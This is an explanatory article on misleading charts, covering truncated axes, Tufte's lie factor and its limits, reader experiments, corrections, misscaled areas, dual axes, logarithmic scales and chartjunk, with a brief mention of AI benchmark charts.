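# Misleading graphs: truncated axes, lie factors and chart crimes in AI claims

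## How a chart made from true numbers can mislead

A misleading graph gives readers a false idea of the data behind it, whether or not the data are correct. A designer can plot correct figures on a scale that exaggerates them, or show only the figures that suit an argument. People who collect bad examples online half-jokingly call them chart crimes, a name that includes honest mistakes as well as deliberate tricks. Journalists, statisticians, accountants and psychologists have written about the problem since at least the 1950s. It matters for artificial intelligence because developers often announce new models with charts of their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to compare AI models.

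Every chart encodes numbers as visual properties. A bar chart uses length, so a bar twice as long should stand for a number twice as large. A line chart uses the position of its points, and the slope between them shows how fast the number changes. A bubble chart uses area. Readers need the scale printed along the axis to convert these properties back into numbers. But someone who skips the scale still gets an impression of the amounts from the lengths or slopes. If the chart's baseline (the value at which its axis begins) is well above zero, that impression can be badly wrong.

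Readers seem to remember the picture better than the scale. *The Pictorial–Semantic–Task Framework for Understanding Graph Comprehension* (Tsai, Hahn and Siegler, 2026) describes four studies with 12-year-olds and adults in the United States and China. Participants looked at a graph for 15 seconds and then judged whether a second graph conveyed the same information. In every group, accuracy for visual features such as the direction or steepness of a trend was above 85%. When the graphs differed in their axis labels or scales, and the first graph was no longer on the screen, US children caught the difference 36% of the time and the other groups 54% to 61%. People did better with the two graphs side by side, so part of the problem is memory. The studies didn't measure how far people misjudge sizes, but they make such misjudgements easy to understand, because a reader needs the scale to correct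 a distorted picture.

### From the Gee-Whiz Graph to the lie factor

The journalist Darrell Huff described the basic trick in 1954 in *How to Lie with Statistics*, which outsold every other statistical text over the next fifty years, according to *Darrell Huff and Fifty Years of How to Lie with Statistics* (Steele, 2005). The chapter "The Gee-Whiz Graph" starts with an undistorted line chart of national income, which rises 10% in a year. Huff then cuts off the empty space under the line. The figures and the curve stay the same, but the line now climbs halfway up the page. "Nothing has been falsified—except the impression that it gives," Huff wrote. If each mark on the vertical axis also stands for a tenth as many dollars, the same modest rise looks spectacular.

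Huff also cited a real advertisement announcing that government payrolls were up, above a line that rose from near the bottom of the chart to the top. Payrolls had gone from about $19.5 million to $20.2 million, an increase of under 4%. Huff reckoned that the drawing made it look like more than 400%.

The statistician Edward Tufte turned this kind of comparison into a general measure called the lie factor. Tufte (2001), in *The Visual Display of Quantitative Information*, first published in 1983, says that the size of anything on the page, as measured with a ruler, should be directly proportional to the number it represents. The lie factor is the proportional change shown in the graphic divided by the proportional change in the data, so an accurate chart scores 1. Tufte treats anything above 1.05 or below 0.95 as substantial distortion, and reports that almost all distortions overstate the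 change, with lie factors of two to five "not uncommon".

Tufte's extreme example comes from the *New York Times* of August 1978. The newspaper drew US fuel-economy standards as lines across a road running towards the horizon. The standard was to rise from 18 miles per gallon in 1978 to 27.5 in 1985:

(27.5 − 18) / 18 = 53%

On the page, the line for 1978 was 0.6 inches long and the line for 1985 was 5.3 inches:

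(5.3 − 0.6) / 0.6 = 783%

Dividing 783 by 53 gives a lie factor of 14.8. The perspective drawing caused the distortion, and the chart had no numerical axis to truncate.

For bars on a truncated axis (one that begins above zero although all the values are positive), no ruler is necessary. Suppose the first bar stands for a value *a*, the second for a value *b*, and the axis starts at *t*. The heights of the bars are then in the proportion *a* − *t* to *b* − *t*. The change in the drawing is (*b* − *a*)/(*a* − *t*) and the change in the data is (*b* − *a*)/*a*. Dividing the drawing's change by the data's change cancels *b* − *a*:

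lie factor = *a* / (*a* − *t*)

The lie factor depends only on the fraction of the first bar that the axis cuts off, not on the second value. Cutting off half gives a lie factor of 2, and cutting off nine tenths gives 10. Tufte's tolerance is very strict, because an axis that starts at just 5% of the first value exceeds it.

A well-known television chart shows how much bars can exaggerate a difference when the axis starts just below the smaller value. In July 2012, according to Cairo's *How Charts Lie* (2019), Fox News reported that President Obama planned to let the Bush-era cut in the top federal tax rate expire, which would raise the rate from 35% to 39.6%. Fox drew the two rates as bars on an axis that started at 34, so one bar was 1 unit tall and the other 5.6. The numbers were on the screen for a few seconds, in tiny type. *Truncating the Y-Axis* (Correll, Bertini and Franconeri, 2019)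 reproduces the chart and rounds the apparent difference to six times, while the true ratio is 1.13 to 1. By the formula, the lie factor is 35/(35 − 34), or 35, because a 13% increase in the rate became a 460% increase in height. *Graphical Integrity*, a course page, gives a lie factor of almost 34, measured with a ruler on the screen.

### Limits of the lie factor

A lie factor such as 35 is less objective than it looks. In *Computing Lie Factor by Dividing Percentages*, a post on Tufte's own website, Lebedev (2001) argued that Tufte had calculated the measure incorrectly. The lines in the fuel-economy chart grew by a factor of 8.83 and the data by a factor of 1.53, so Lebedev divided the first by the second to get 5.78. By this method, a graphic that shows a doubling as a quadrupling has a lie factor of 2, whereas Tufte's method, which divides percentage increases, gives 300/100, or 3.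 Another reader, Jim Heimer, replied that the answer depends on what "size of effect" means, and that Tufte gets to define the measure because he invented it.

Heimer is right about the definition, but a percentage change depends on which value is the base. If we read the tax chart from right to left, as a cut from 39.6% to 35%, the lie factor becomes 39.6/5.6, or about 7, although the drawing is the same. A third reader, Richard Schwartz, preferred to measure changes with natural logarithms, which give a rise and the matching fall the same size. The table applies each approach to both charts.

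| How the change is measured | Fuel-economy chart | Tax-rate chart |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage of the earlier value (Tufte) | 14.8 | 35 |
| Percentage of the later value | 2.6 | 7.1 |
| Later value divided by earlier value (Lebedev) | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| Natural logarithm of that ratio | 5.1 | 14.0 |

Lebedev's ratio ranks the fuel-economy drawing as more distorted than the tax chart, but the other calculations reverse that order. So a lie factor means little unless its base is stated. The earlier value seems the natural base for the tax chart, since Fox was telling viewers about a coming increase.

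The lie factor also requires a chart whose drawn sizes should be proportional to the numbers, such as a bar chart. Whether a line chart meets this requirement is much less clear, because readers mainly notice the slope. Huff's trick of stretching the vertical scale makes a line steeper but doesn't change the lie factor, because it multiplies every height by the same amount. Cairo, whom Correll and colleagues quote, usually asks for a zero baseline only where height or length represents the value, a rule that other writers dispute.

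Some scales have no natural zero, so the lie factor can depend on the unit. If a temperature rises from 57°F on an axis that starts at 56°F, the lie factor is 57. Relabeling the same drawing in Celsius lowers it to 25, and using kelvins raises it to about 517.

The lie factor also doesn't measure whether a difference matters. Nightingale's *The Lie Factor and the Baseline Paradox* compares two charts of average global temperature. One zooms in on the range of the data and has a lie factor of about 110. The other, which the political commentator Steven Hayward published as a correction, extends down to zero and has a lie factor far closer to 1, but the warming almost disappears. Hayward's chart would be the better one if lie factor were the only test, but it is a poor guide to the data because it hides a change of a couple of degrees, which is large for the climate.

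Tufte measured the printed graphic rather than readers' perception of it, because experiments had found that people see the same shape differently depending on experience and context. A lie factor of 35 therefore does not mean that viewers thought the tax rise was 35 times its real size.

Accounting researchers check the charts in company reports with the graph discrepancy index, which is the lie factor minus one, expressed as a percentage. An accurate chart scores 0. An article in the Journal of Accountancy gives the example of bars for $204 and $208 on an axis that starts at $200. Measured with a ruler, the second bar is 101.2% taller than the first, but the amount it represents is only 1.96% larger, which gives an index of 5,064%. (The exact lie factor is 51, for an index of 5,000%; the difference is measurement error.) The article also examines 70 annual reports from US companies. Of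 the 64 that contained graphs, 13 had obviously altered vertical scales, with a median index of 153% and a maximum of 913%. These correspond to lie factors of about 2.5 and 10, so the median is within the range that Tufte called not uncommon, and the tax chart is far outside anything in the sample.

The index has the same weaknesses as the lie factor. For instance, both require a division by zero when the data do not change. Mather, Mather and Ramsay (2005) examined the index's mathematics in *An investigation into the measurement of graph distortion in financial reports* and proposed a replacement, the relative graph discrepancy index. The replacement behaved more consistently in their simulations, but they offered it as a start, not a definitive measure.

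### Distorted drawings and selected data

All these measures compare a drawing with the numbers plotted in it, so they can't detect a misleading choice of numbers. Tufte reprints a *New York Times* chart from 1978 in which airlines' commission payments to travel agents appear to plunge in the final year. The designer had plotted six months of payments for 1978 beside full years for 1976 and 1977, so the apparent decline came from the unequal periods, however accurately the lines were drawn.

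Cairo gives a subtler example from early 2018, when the economist Paul Krugman wrote that the United States had no crime wave, only "a few recent bobbles", and supported this with a chart of the murder rate from 1960 to 2014. The FBI already had solid figures for 2016 and a preliminary estimate for 2017, and the rate had risen in each of the three missing years. Krugman was right about the long-term decline, but the missing years were directly relevant to his claim about bobbles. Cairo thinks Krugman more likely left them out through carelessness than on purpose.

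In describing how charts mislead, Cairo gives one chapter to poor design, which includes distorted drawing, and the others to dubious data, insufficient data, concealed or confusing uncertainty, and patterns that suggest more than the data support. The problems outside design are also harder to catch. In *Misinformed by Visualization*, Lo and colleagues (2022) say that Tufte's proportionality rule covers many basic cases, including truncated axes, but that manipulated data are much harder to detect than a distorted drawing, which readers can spot from the chart itself.

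In *Misleading Beyond Visual Tricks*, Lisnic, Polychronis and colleagues (2023) examined 9,958 English-language Twitter posts with charts about COVID-19, from May 2020 to September 2021. About 12% of the posts had a chart that broke a common design rule. Charts with two different vertical scales appeared in 5.4% of all posts, and charts with truncated axes in just 1.2%.

Bad reasoning was far more frequent. Of the 1,539 posts that used a chart to argue a point, 84% contained a reasoning error, such as a causal claim that the chart could not support or cherry-picked data. One user compared US case counts for July and August 2020 with those for the same weeks of 2021 to suggest that vaccination had failed, but left out the steep fall in cases in spring 2021. Only 11% of the posts with reasoning errors also broke a design rule, compared with 13% of the posts without them. The Visualization Design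 Lab's *How People Actually Lie With Charts* (2023), the team's own summary, says that visual tricks led fewer than 1% of posters to misinterpret a chart. This fits Tufte's view that most people have fairly good "graphical lie detectors".

The headline comparison depends partly on how the team defined "misleading", though. They counted a post only if its text drew a faulty conclusion, so a truncated chart under a neutral caption could not count, even if it misled viewers. They chose this definition because four people who rated 400 posts for deceptiveness had very low agreement (0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect and the usual minimum is 0.667). But it makes the study much better evidence about how posters argue than about how viewers misread charts. The more solid result is that design faults were no more common in the faulty arguments than elsewhere.

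Lo and colleagues had found something close to the reverse in a collection of 1,143 charts. Lisnic and colleagues calculated that 57% of that collection had faults of design or perception, and only 7% were faithful plots with a misleading message. The samples probably explain most of the gap. Lo and colleagues gathered charts that people had already tagged as misleading, and people are more likely to tag faults they can see. The Twitter sample is skewed in a different way. Of the 1,539 posts that argued a point, 885 used a screenshot of an existing chart from a source such as a government, news outlet or data website, so the person making the argument had usually not drawn the chart. A company that charts its own product's results does both, so the proportions there could well be different.

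## Truncated and broken axes, and their effect on readers

Writers on charts disagree about when an axis may start above zero. Huff wanted a zero baseline on every chart of positive values. Willard Brinton's 1939 handbook *Graphic Presentation* was less strict, according to a survey of the dispute by Correll and colleagues. Brinton wanted charts to include zero normally, but thought it could be safe to leave it out when readers care about absolute rather than relative change. In that case, he wanted the chart to show the omission in a way readers will notice, such as a torn edge along the bottom.

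More recent writers often require a zero baseline for bar charts but not for line charts. Cairo argues that line charts don't need one because they encode numbers as position and angle, which a higher baseline doesn't distort. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West, who run the critical-thinking website Calling Bullshit, also exempt line charts, and recommend an axis that spans little more than the range of the data. Tufte exempts time series, which he says should have "a baseline that shows the data, not the zero point". The data journalist Chad Skelton is stricter, and thinks most line charts should start at zero, unless the zero is arbitrary or a small but important change would otherwise be invisible.

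Global temperature meets both of Skelton's conditions. Hayward's chart, which the magazine *National Review* tweeted, starts at 0°F, so a rise from 57°F to 59°F lifts the line by 3.5% of its height. Correll and colleagues print the chart beside Fox's tax-rate bars as examples of axes that seem deceptive. Stock prices are similar, because a change that looks tiny on an axis that starts at zero can cost investors a lot of money.

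The dispute also includes two claims that experiments can test: that truncation does less harm in line charts, and that a visible mark on the axis protects readers. In a 2020 blog post for Tableau, which makes charting software, Correll nicknamed people who hold the first view "line chart exceptionalists" and people who hold the second "signalers".

### Experiments with bars, lines and broken axes

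*How Deceptive are Deceptive Visualizations?* (Pandey et al., 2015) reported an early crowdsourced experiment on four ways of distorting a chart. *A Lie Reveals the Truth* (Ritchie, Wigdor and Chevalier, 2019) repeated the truncated-axis part with 75 people per version. Participants saw two bars showing access to safe drinking water in two invented towns, and rated how much better off one town was, from 1 ("slightly better") to 5 ("substantially better"). The average rating was 1.61 with a full axis and 2.81 with a truncated one. A quarter of the people who saw only the truncated chart gave the highest rating, although the real difference was small.

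Correll and colleagues tested whether truncation affects line charts less than bar charts. In their first experiment, 40 recruits each saw 48 bar and line charts with axes that started at 0, 25 or 50 on a percentage scale. The values changed by 12.5% or 25%, and the recruits rated from 1 to 5 how different the values were or how quickly they were changing. Ratings rose with each step of truncation, and starting the axis at 25 instead of 0 added 0.36 points on average. The experiment found no significant difference between bars and lines. Cairo is right that the two kinds of chart encode numbers differently, but truncating the axis both steepens lines and widens the gap between bar heights, and people seem to respond to both.

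The second experiment tested warning marks on truncated bar charts, with 32 recruits. One design was a broken axis, which has a visible gap or mark to show that part of the scale is missing. Correll and colleagues put the gap in the bars as well as the axis. In another, the bars faded out at the bottom, as if they continued below the edge of the chart. The visible bars were otherwise as tall as in an ordinary truncated chart. Ratings didn't differ significantly between the designs, but the result was borderline (p = 0.05), and an experiment this small could easily miss a modest benefit. The marks clearly didn't remove the exaggeration, since ratings still rose as the axis started higher.

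To check whether people were ignoring the numbers on the axis, Correll and colleagues had 25 more recruits type in the values of the first and last bars before giving each rating. Their estimates of the change were about equally accurate wherever the axis started, yet they still rated the change as larger on truncated axes. So the exaggeration doesn't depend on misreading the scale. Someone can know that a figure has gone from 60 to 70 and still feel that the rise is big because it looks big on the chart.

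*Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers* (Yang, Restrepo and Stanley, 2019) reports five studies in which truncation made differences look larger to 83.5% of participants. The effect persisted after the researchers taught people about truncated axes. PhD students in both the humanities and quantitative fields were susceptible, although the quantitative students were slightly more resistant when they had no warning. The 83.5% figure is the share of participants affected and doesn't measure how large the exaggeration was for each of them.

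Most of these ratings have no correct answer, so we can call the higher ones mistaken only if we assume that the full axis gives the right impression. Witt (2019), in *Graph Construction*, challenged that assumption in five experiments with 9 to 20 college students each. The students judged whether bar or line charts of simulated memory-test scores showed no effect or a small, medium or big one. Witt compared their answers with a convention in psychology that expresses effects in standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual scores are spread) and counts 0.8 as big.

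On an axis from 0 to 100, students called 86% of the effects null or small, although half were medium or big. On the tightest axis that fitted the data, they called 49% of the real effects big, when at most a third were. They did best when the axis covered one to two standard deviations. The same effect looks bigger on a narrower axis because it fills more of the height. The scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, so a big effect of 8 points takes up 8% of the height of the full axis but more than half of a 15-point axis.

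Witt's method works only in fields where the standard deviation is a sensible unit of comparison. Witt also leaves open whether the method suits bar charts, because it truncates the axis. Plotting points instead of bars avoids this problem. Like Witt, Correll and colleagues reject the rule that every axis must start at zero, and they want designers to choose the axis according to which differences matter. This requires a lot of trust in designers, some of whom want the difference to look large.

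### When truncation reverses a comparison

In *To Cut or Not To Cut?*, Long and Kay (2024) asked questions that have correct answers and found that the harm depends on what the reader is comparing. Truncation stretches every difference on a chart by the same factor, so the larger of two differences still looks larger. But it can change which of two growth rates looks larger. Suppose A rises from 80 to 100 and B from 60 to 72, so A grows by 25% and B by 20%. If the axis starts at *t*, the bars grow by 20/(80 − *t*) for A and 12/(60 − *t*) for B. These are equal when *t* is 30, and B's is larger when *t* is between 30 and 60.

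| Axis starts at | Apparent growth of A | Apparent growth of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 20% |
| 30 | 40% | 40% |
| 50 | 67% | 120% |

On any axis that starts above 30 and below 60, B appears to grow faster than A, although A actually grows faster. Truncation cuts the same amount off both series, which removes a larger share of B's first bar because that bar is shorter. B's growth is therefore exaggerated more, with a lie factor of 6 against 2.7 for A when the axis starts at 50. Long and Kay show that truncation can reverse the order only if the series that actually grows faster also has the larger absolute rise.

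They then tested this by analysing answers from 122 participants. The charts showed a company's monthly profits in two years as pairs of bars, and each participant answered one kind of question, such as which month had the greater difference or the greater percentage change. Truncation barely affected comparisons of differences. When people estimated a single difference, axes that reversed the apparent order of growth increased their average error by only about 0.6 units on a 100-unit scale. When people compared growth, truncation did no detectable harm if it kept the true order, but if it reversed the order, the chance of a correct answer fell by about 12.5 percentage points.

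Only 29 people compared growth rates, so the exact size of that fall is uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 5.5 to 19.5 points). All the participants had practised with feedback and knew what to look for, so casual readers would probably do worse.

Long and Kay accept truncation when designers know that readers will compare differences. If readers will compare growth, the axis should at least preserve the true order. A fixed truncated axis is probably a bad choice when designers can't predict how readers will use the chart, as is usually the case for newspapers and companies that publish AI benchmark charts.

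### The case that truncation matters less

Driessen, Vos and colleagues concluded in *Misleading graphs in context* (2022) that truncated axes mislead people less than experts expect. They analysed answers from 247 US adults who had seen a line chart of a growing population of "Bluebeaks", a fictional bird in Denmark. The axis started either at zero or two standard deviations below the average. The accompanying story described the bird either as endangered or as an invader disrupting the ecosystem. Participants judged the situation from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good), estimated the percentage increase, and took a four-question test of graph literacy, the ability to read and interpret charts.

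The true increase was about 16%. People who saw the full axis estimated about 19% on average, and people who saw the truncated one about 29%. In a regression that controlled for the story and demographics, the truncated chart raised estimates by 9.12 percentage points (p < 0.001). But when Driessen and colleagues added graph literacy to the model, the coefficient for the truncated chart fell to 5.68 and was no longer significant, and they wrote that the effect "vanishes".

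It probably doesn't. The larger model includes an interaction, a term that lets the effect of truncation vary with literacy. In such a model, the coefficient for the truncated chart describes only people whose literacy score is zero. The average score was about 1.74 out of 4, with a standard deviation of about half a point, so hardly anyone can have scored zero. For a person with an average score, the coefficients in the published table give:

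5.68 + 1.96 × 1.74 ≈ 9.1 percentage points

This is practically the same as in the simpler model. Driessen and colleagues don't make this calculation, and their table doesn't contain enough information to compute a confidence interval for it. Still, it suggests that adding the interaction changed the meaning of the coefficient, not the effect of the chart. The interaction is also far too uncertain to support their conclusion that truncation mainly misleads people with low graph literacy, and its sign instead suggests a larger effect among people with higher scores.

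The story affected opinion far more than the truncated axis did. People who read that the bird was endangered rated the situation 1.86 points higher than those who read that it was an invader, while the truncated chart added 0.25 points in the simpler model. But the story determined whether an increase in Bluebeaks was good or bad news, and the axis could only change how large the increase seemed. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that charts in general persuade less than words, but better evidence that people can overestimate a trend without changing their opinion of it much.

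Other studies don't settle whether graph literacy protects people. Yang and colleagues found that it did not predict how strongly truncation affected someone. Ritchie and colleagues found lower ratings among people who were more familiar with charts, but they pooled the truncated and full charts for this analysis, so these people may just give lower ratings to everything.

### Corrections and animated axes

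A corrected chart might remove the effect even if warning marks and lessons don't. *Debunking strategies for misleading bar charts* (Wijnker, Smeets and colleagues, 2022) tested four kinds of correction on 441 US participants. The charts used World Health Organization data and showed two bars that differed by 10–20%. Participants rated the difference from 0 (very small) to 100 (very big). After rating four truncated charts, each participant saw one kind of correction: accurately drawn charts, visual cues to read carefully, written cues, or warnings about possible deceit.

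Ratings fell by 12 points on average, and the accurately drawn charts lowered them most. The test's design partly explains that advantage, because people who received an accurate chart rated a picture in which the difference looked smaller. A week later, 400 of the participants rated the original truncated charts again. Their ratings were 6 points lower than the first time, and it no longer mattered which correction they had seen.

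The corrections helped much less with new charts. Wijnker and colleagues calculated a "misled score", which is a person's rating of a truncated chart minus the median rating that other people gave an accurate version. For new charts, it fell from 32 to 28 and was still 28 a week later, so about seven eighths of the exaggeration remained. The study had no group without corrections, so some of even this improvement could have come from practice with the task.

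In *Debunking misleading graphs effectively* (2026), Wijnker, Burger and colleagues ran a similar survey of 130 vocationally educated people aged 16 to 25 in the Netherlands, using pie and pictorial charts as well as bar charts. Corrections lowered ratings by 10 points, whether they kept the original colourful design or simplified it. On new charts, the misleading versions scored 6.01 points higher than the accurate ones, compared with 8.43 before the corrections. Higher graph literacy again gave no detectable protection.

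Interviews with ten vocational students suggest why noticing a truncated axis isn't enough. Before the corrections, many noticed that the axis didn't start at zero but drew no conclusion from it. One read out that it started at 250 and went up to 550 in steps of 50. Afterwards, the students spotted almost all the truncated axes and called them misleading.

Ritchie and colleagues tried to combine the advantages of a full and a truncated axis. The reader presses and holds a control while the bars stretch or shrink smoothly between the two scales. In the drinking-water experiment, people who saw the truncated view first and then the full one gave an average rating of 1.88, well below the 2.81 for the truncated chart alone. With the full view first, the average was 2.12, which was not significantly better than the truncated chart alone. The researchers had expected the opposite, because first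 impressions usually stick. However, the two orders didn't differ significantly, so it is too early to say that order matters.

They also tested the design in a laboratory with 20 students, five for each version. Three of the five who started with the full view accepted an exaggerated claim, as did two of the five who had only truncated charts. Nobody in the other two groups did. One of the three trusted the truncated view more because it showed the exact numbers. But full axes caused a different mistake. Three of the five students who saw only full axes said that a chart didn't support a claim of a rapid fall in US GDP during a recession, while 14 of the other 15 found it at least somewhat supported. These groups are tiny. Also, with the order that worked better online, a reader who never touches the control sees only the exaggerated chart.

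## Misscaled areas, dual axes, logarithmic scales and decoration

A chart can exaggerate a difference without cutting anything off its axis. Huff describes carpenters who earn $60 a week in the United States and $30 in the invented country of Rotundia. A designer draws each wage as a money bag and makes the American bag twice as tall. To keep its shape, the bag must also be twice as wide, so it covers four times the area on the page. Readers also know that a bag has depth, and one twice as tall, wide and deep would hold eight times as much money.

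The true increase in the data is 100%, but the drawing's area grows by 300%, a lie factor of 3, and its implied volume by 700%, a lie factor of 7. A designer could claim that the chart is accurate because the lie factor is 1 if only the height counts.

Magazines still print charts that show quantities as pictures of different sizes. *Interpretation of Quantities Displayed in Pictorial Charts* reproduces a 2017 example from a German motoring magazine, which used clouds to compare cars' nitrogen oxide emissions with the permitted levels. Readers cannot tell from the clouds whether to compare heights, areas or volumes.

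### Why correctly scaled areas are still hard to read

Making the area proportional to the number corrects the drawing, but people judge area poorly. In 1984 the statisticians William Cleveland and Robert McGill ranked encodings by how accurately people read them. Position along a common scale came first, then length and angle, then area, then volume. Their own experiments covered only position, length and angle.

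*A Study on Dual-Scale Data Charts* (Isenberg, Bezerianos and colleagues, 2011) found an order consistent with this ranking, although it didn't test areas either. Fifteen people judged one mark on a chart as a percentage of another. The average error was 6.5 percentage points for positions, 8.1 for lengths and 16 for slopes.

Psychologists often describe how people judge area with a power law, in which perceived size grows as the true area raised to an exponent. The exponent is typically about 0.7, though it varies between people and experiments. At 0.7, a circle with twice the area looks only about 1.6 times as large (2^0.7). The fourfold area of Huff's money bag would look about 2.6 times as large, so the misjudgement offsets only part of the exaggeration. Designers could enlarge the bigger circles to compensate, but the chart would then mislead anyone who judges areas correctly.

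Areas are still useful when the numbers cover a huge range and readers need only a rough idea. If one city has 10,000 times as many cases of a disease as another, its bar must be 10,000 times as long, but its circle only 100 times as wide. For a comparison as simple as Huff's, two identical bags beside one bag would show the doubling correctly.

Three-dimensional pie charts also distort areas. Suppose a pie has four equal slices, at the front, back, left and right. Tilting it until it looks half as tall makes the front and back slices span 127° each at the centre, and the side slices only 53°. The tilt also exposes the pie's outer edge, most of which belongs to the front slice. If the height of the visible edge is a fifth of the pie's radius, the front slice takes up 34% of the coloured area and the back slice 20%, although both stand for 25%. True perspective would enlarge the front slice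 further.

The measured harm is smaller than this geometry suggests. Bateman, Mandryk and colleagues, in *Useful Junk?* (2010), cite one experiment in which adding a third dimension to pie charts slightly reduced accuracy, and another in which people read 3D bar and pie charts more slowly than flat ones but about as accurately. Driessen and colleagues cite studies in which people understood flat bar charts better than 3D ones. The depth of a 3D pie carries no data, so it offers little benefit to justify even a small loss of accuracy or speed.

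### Dual-axis charts

A dual-axis chart plots two series against two different vertical scales, usually one on each side. The designer chooses where each scale begins and ends, and can therefore make very different trends look the same. Suppose one series rises steadily from 10 to 20 and another from 100 to 110. If each axis spans exactly the range of its own series, both lines run from the bottom left corner to the top right and coincide, even though the first series has doubled and the second has grown by only 10%.

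The designer can also decide whether the lines cross:

| Axis for the series rising from 10 to 20 | Axis for the series rising from 100 to 110 | What readers see |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 | 100 to 110 | The two lines coincide |
| 0 to 30 | 100 to 110 | The second line starts lower and overtakes halfway |
| 0 to 30 | 90 to 110 | The second line is higher throughout |

When two lines share a scale, they cross where their values are equal, as when one party overtakes another in the polls. In the table's second row, the lines have different scales and cross when one series is at 15 and the other at 105, so the crossing doesn't mark any particular event.

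PolicyViz's *Avoiding the Dual Axis Chart* (2022) shows how distracting dual axes can be, using a chart of US road deaths and miles driven per person. The lines cross in 1989, which draws attention to that year even though the crossing may mean nothing. The gridlines match only the left axis, so it is also hard to tell whether miles driven per person that year were closer to 8,000 or 9,000.

Isenberg and colleagues tested a related design in the same experiment, which had 10,800 trials. They split one dataset into two parts and drew them on top of each other, each with its own horizontal scale. Participants compared values across the parts. This superimposed chart did worst overall. In the position task, people took 8.1 seconds per answer, compared with 3.2 seconds for an ordinary chart, and their typical error was about 4 percentage points, compared with less than 1 (converted from the logarithmic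 scores in the paper). All but one participant ranked it last.

The ordinary chart had an advantage because the researchers chose only values that were easy to see on it. More importantly, the experiment didn't use two unlike series with separate vertical axes. Isenberg and colleagues expected similar results for other superimposed designs, but they didn't test whether such charts make people see relationships that aren't there. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that overlapping scales are slow and confusing to read. The argument that dual axes can create spurious matches and crossings rests mainly on the arithmetic, which is convincing without an experiment.

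Putting both series on one ordinary scale often fails too, because the smaller one can end up as a flat line near the bottom. *Misinformed by Visualization* attributes both this and the dual axis to the same problem, a difference in magnitude. One solution is an indexed chart, which sets each series to 100 at the start. The series in the example would then end at 200 and 110, making their different growth obvious. *RemixTape* (2024) describes a tool for presenting business metrics, which uses indexed charts and doesn't let users make dual-axis ones. However, an unusually low starting value makes all later growth in an indexed chart look impressive. When the absolute values matter, separate stacked panels with the same dates keep both sets of units and avoid the false crossings.

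A second axis is harmless when it only converts the units of the first. A temperature chart can have Celsius on the left and Fahrenheit on the right, because the conversion formula fixes how the two scales line up.

### Logarithmic scales

On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal ratios. Take a quantity that triples at every step, from 1 to 3 to 9 to 27:

| Value | Height on a linear axis from 0 to 27 | Height on a logarithmic axis from 1 to 27 |
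|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 0% |
| 3 | 11% | 33% |
| 9 | 33% | 67% |
| 27 | 100% | 100% |

The linear chart shows how much each step adds. The first step adds 2 and the last adds 18, so the line bends sharply upwards. On the logarithmic chart, equal distances represent equal ratios. Every step triples the value, so the line is straight and would bend only if the growth rate changed.

Each scale can therefore obscure a change that the other shows clearly. If the next value is 54, growth has slowed from a tripling to a doubling. The logarithmic line flattens, but the linear line gets steeper because the new rise of 27 is larger than the previous rise of 18. If the value instead falls from 27 to 20, the drop takes up 26% of the height of the linear chart but only 9% of the logarithmic one. Someone who cares about the total, such as a hospital manager counting beds, could easily underestimate that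 drop on the logarithmic chart.

Logarithmic scales suit points and lines much better than bars, because a logarithmic scale has no zero from which to measure a bar's length. The bar for 9 is twice as long as the bar for 3 if the axis starts at 1, but only 1.3 times as long if it starts at 0.1.

The COVID-19 pandemic brought logarithmic charts to a mass audience, and researchers quickly tested how well people understood them. In *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed about 2,000 US residents the death toll up to mid-April 2020 on either a linear or a logarithmic scale. Asked in which of two periods deaths had risen more, 84% of the linear group answered correctly, compared with 41% of the logarithmic group. Both groups were about equally confident. They also predicted the death toll for a week later. The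 average prediction was 63,429 in the linear group and 71,250 in the logarithmic group, and the actual toll was 54,256.

Romano and colleagues also concluded that the scale changes people's policy preferences, but the evidence for this is much weaker. In their full paper, *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* (2020), simple comparisons of the two randomly assigned groups show no significant difference on any of the four questions about business closures and masks (p-values from 0.46 to 0.97). Differences appear only when the regressions control for other variables, including whether people understood the chart. The scale affected understanding, so controlling for understanding can create a difference between the groups that the scale didn't cause.

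This makes the study easier to reconcile with *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support* (Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues, 2020), which surveyed 2,500 Canadians in early April 2020. The scale had essentially no effect on support for confinement, or on when people expected to return to work. Showing no chart made no difference either. However, 54% of respondents gave confinement the highest possible rating, and most had probably seen many such charts already, so a single chart had little chance of changing their minds.

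Logarithmic charts are better than linear ones for recognising exponential growth early. Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, gave 122 volunteers a short explanation of both scales, showed them the first 20 days of invented outbreaks and asked them to estimate the number of cases on day 30. The volunteers underestimated most on a linear axis that extended to 10,000, where early growth looks almost flat. A chart might need such an axis to include a country with a more advanced outbreak. Estimates from logarithmic charts were close to correct when growth averaged 31% a day, but too low when it was faster.

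These studies probably conflict because their participants answered different kinds of questions. Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, put both kinds to 95 Lithuanian students. One question was about a point halfway between the marks for 100 and 1,000. On a logarithmic scale this means about 300, but many students said 500. Only 42% of the logarithmic group read the value correctly, compared with 86% of the linear group. The logarithmic group did better at predicting which of two countries' outbreaks a third would resemble, with 96% correct against 60%. Neither scale was reliable for numerical forecasts, as students guessed too low with the linear chart and too high with the logarithmic one.

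A two-slide lesson with extra labels on the axis helped some students more than others. On the question about the halfway point, computer science students improved from 35% to 89% correct, and language students from 50% to 58%. Before the lesson, students with mathematical training had not done detectably better than those without it.

A logarithmic axis is reasonable for showing growth rates, as in many charts of AI progress, or values that differ by factors of thousands. For a general audience, it needs plenty of labels between the powers of ten. Romano and colleagues recommend using a linear chart by default, or at least showing both versions. Showing both seems better, since a linear chart alone would hide the early growth that Hutzler's volunteers missed.

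### Decoration and chartjunk

Tufte objected to decoration as well as distortion, and used the term "chartjunk" for decoration that carries no data. Tufte recommended maximising the data-ink ratio, the ink that shows data divided by all the ink in the graphic. The graphic artist Nigel Holmes took the opposite approach in charts for *Time* magazine. Holmes said the charts were for readers who were busy, not unintelligent. Holmes's chart "Monstrous Costs" shows the rise in campaign spending for the US House of Representatives as a monster's teeth. Stephen Few (2011), who writes about data visualisation, complained that the long dispute between the two camps had been based mostly on blind commitment.

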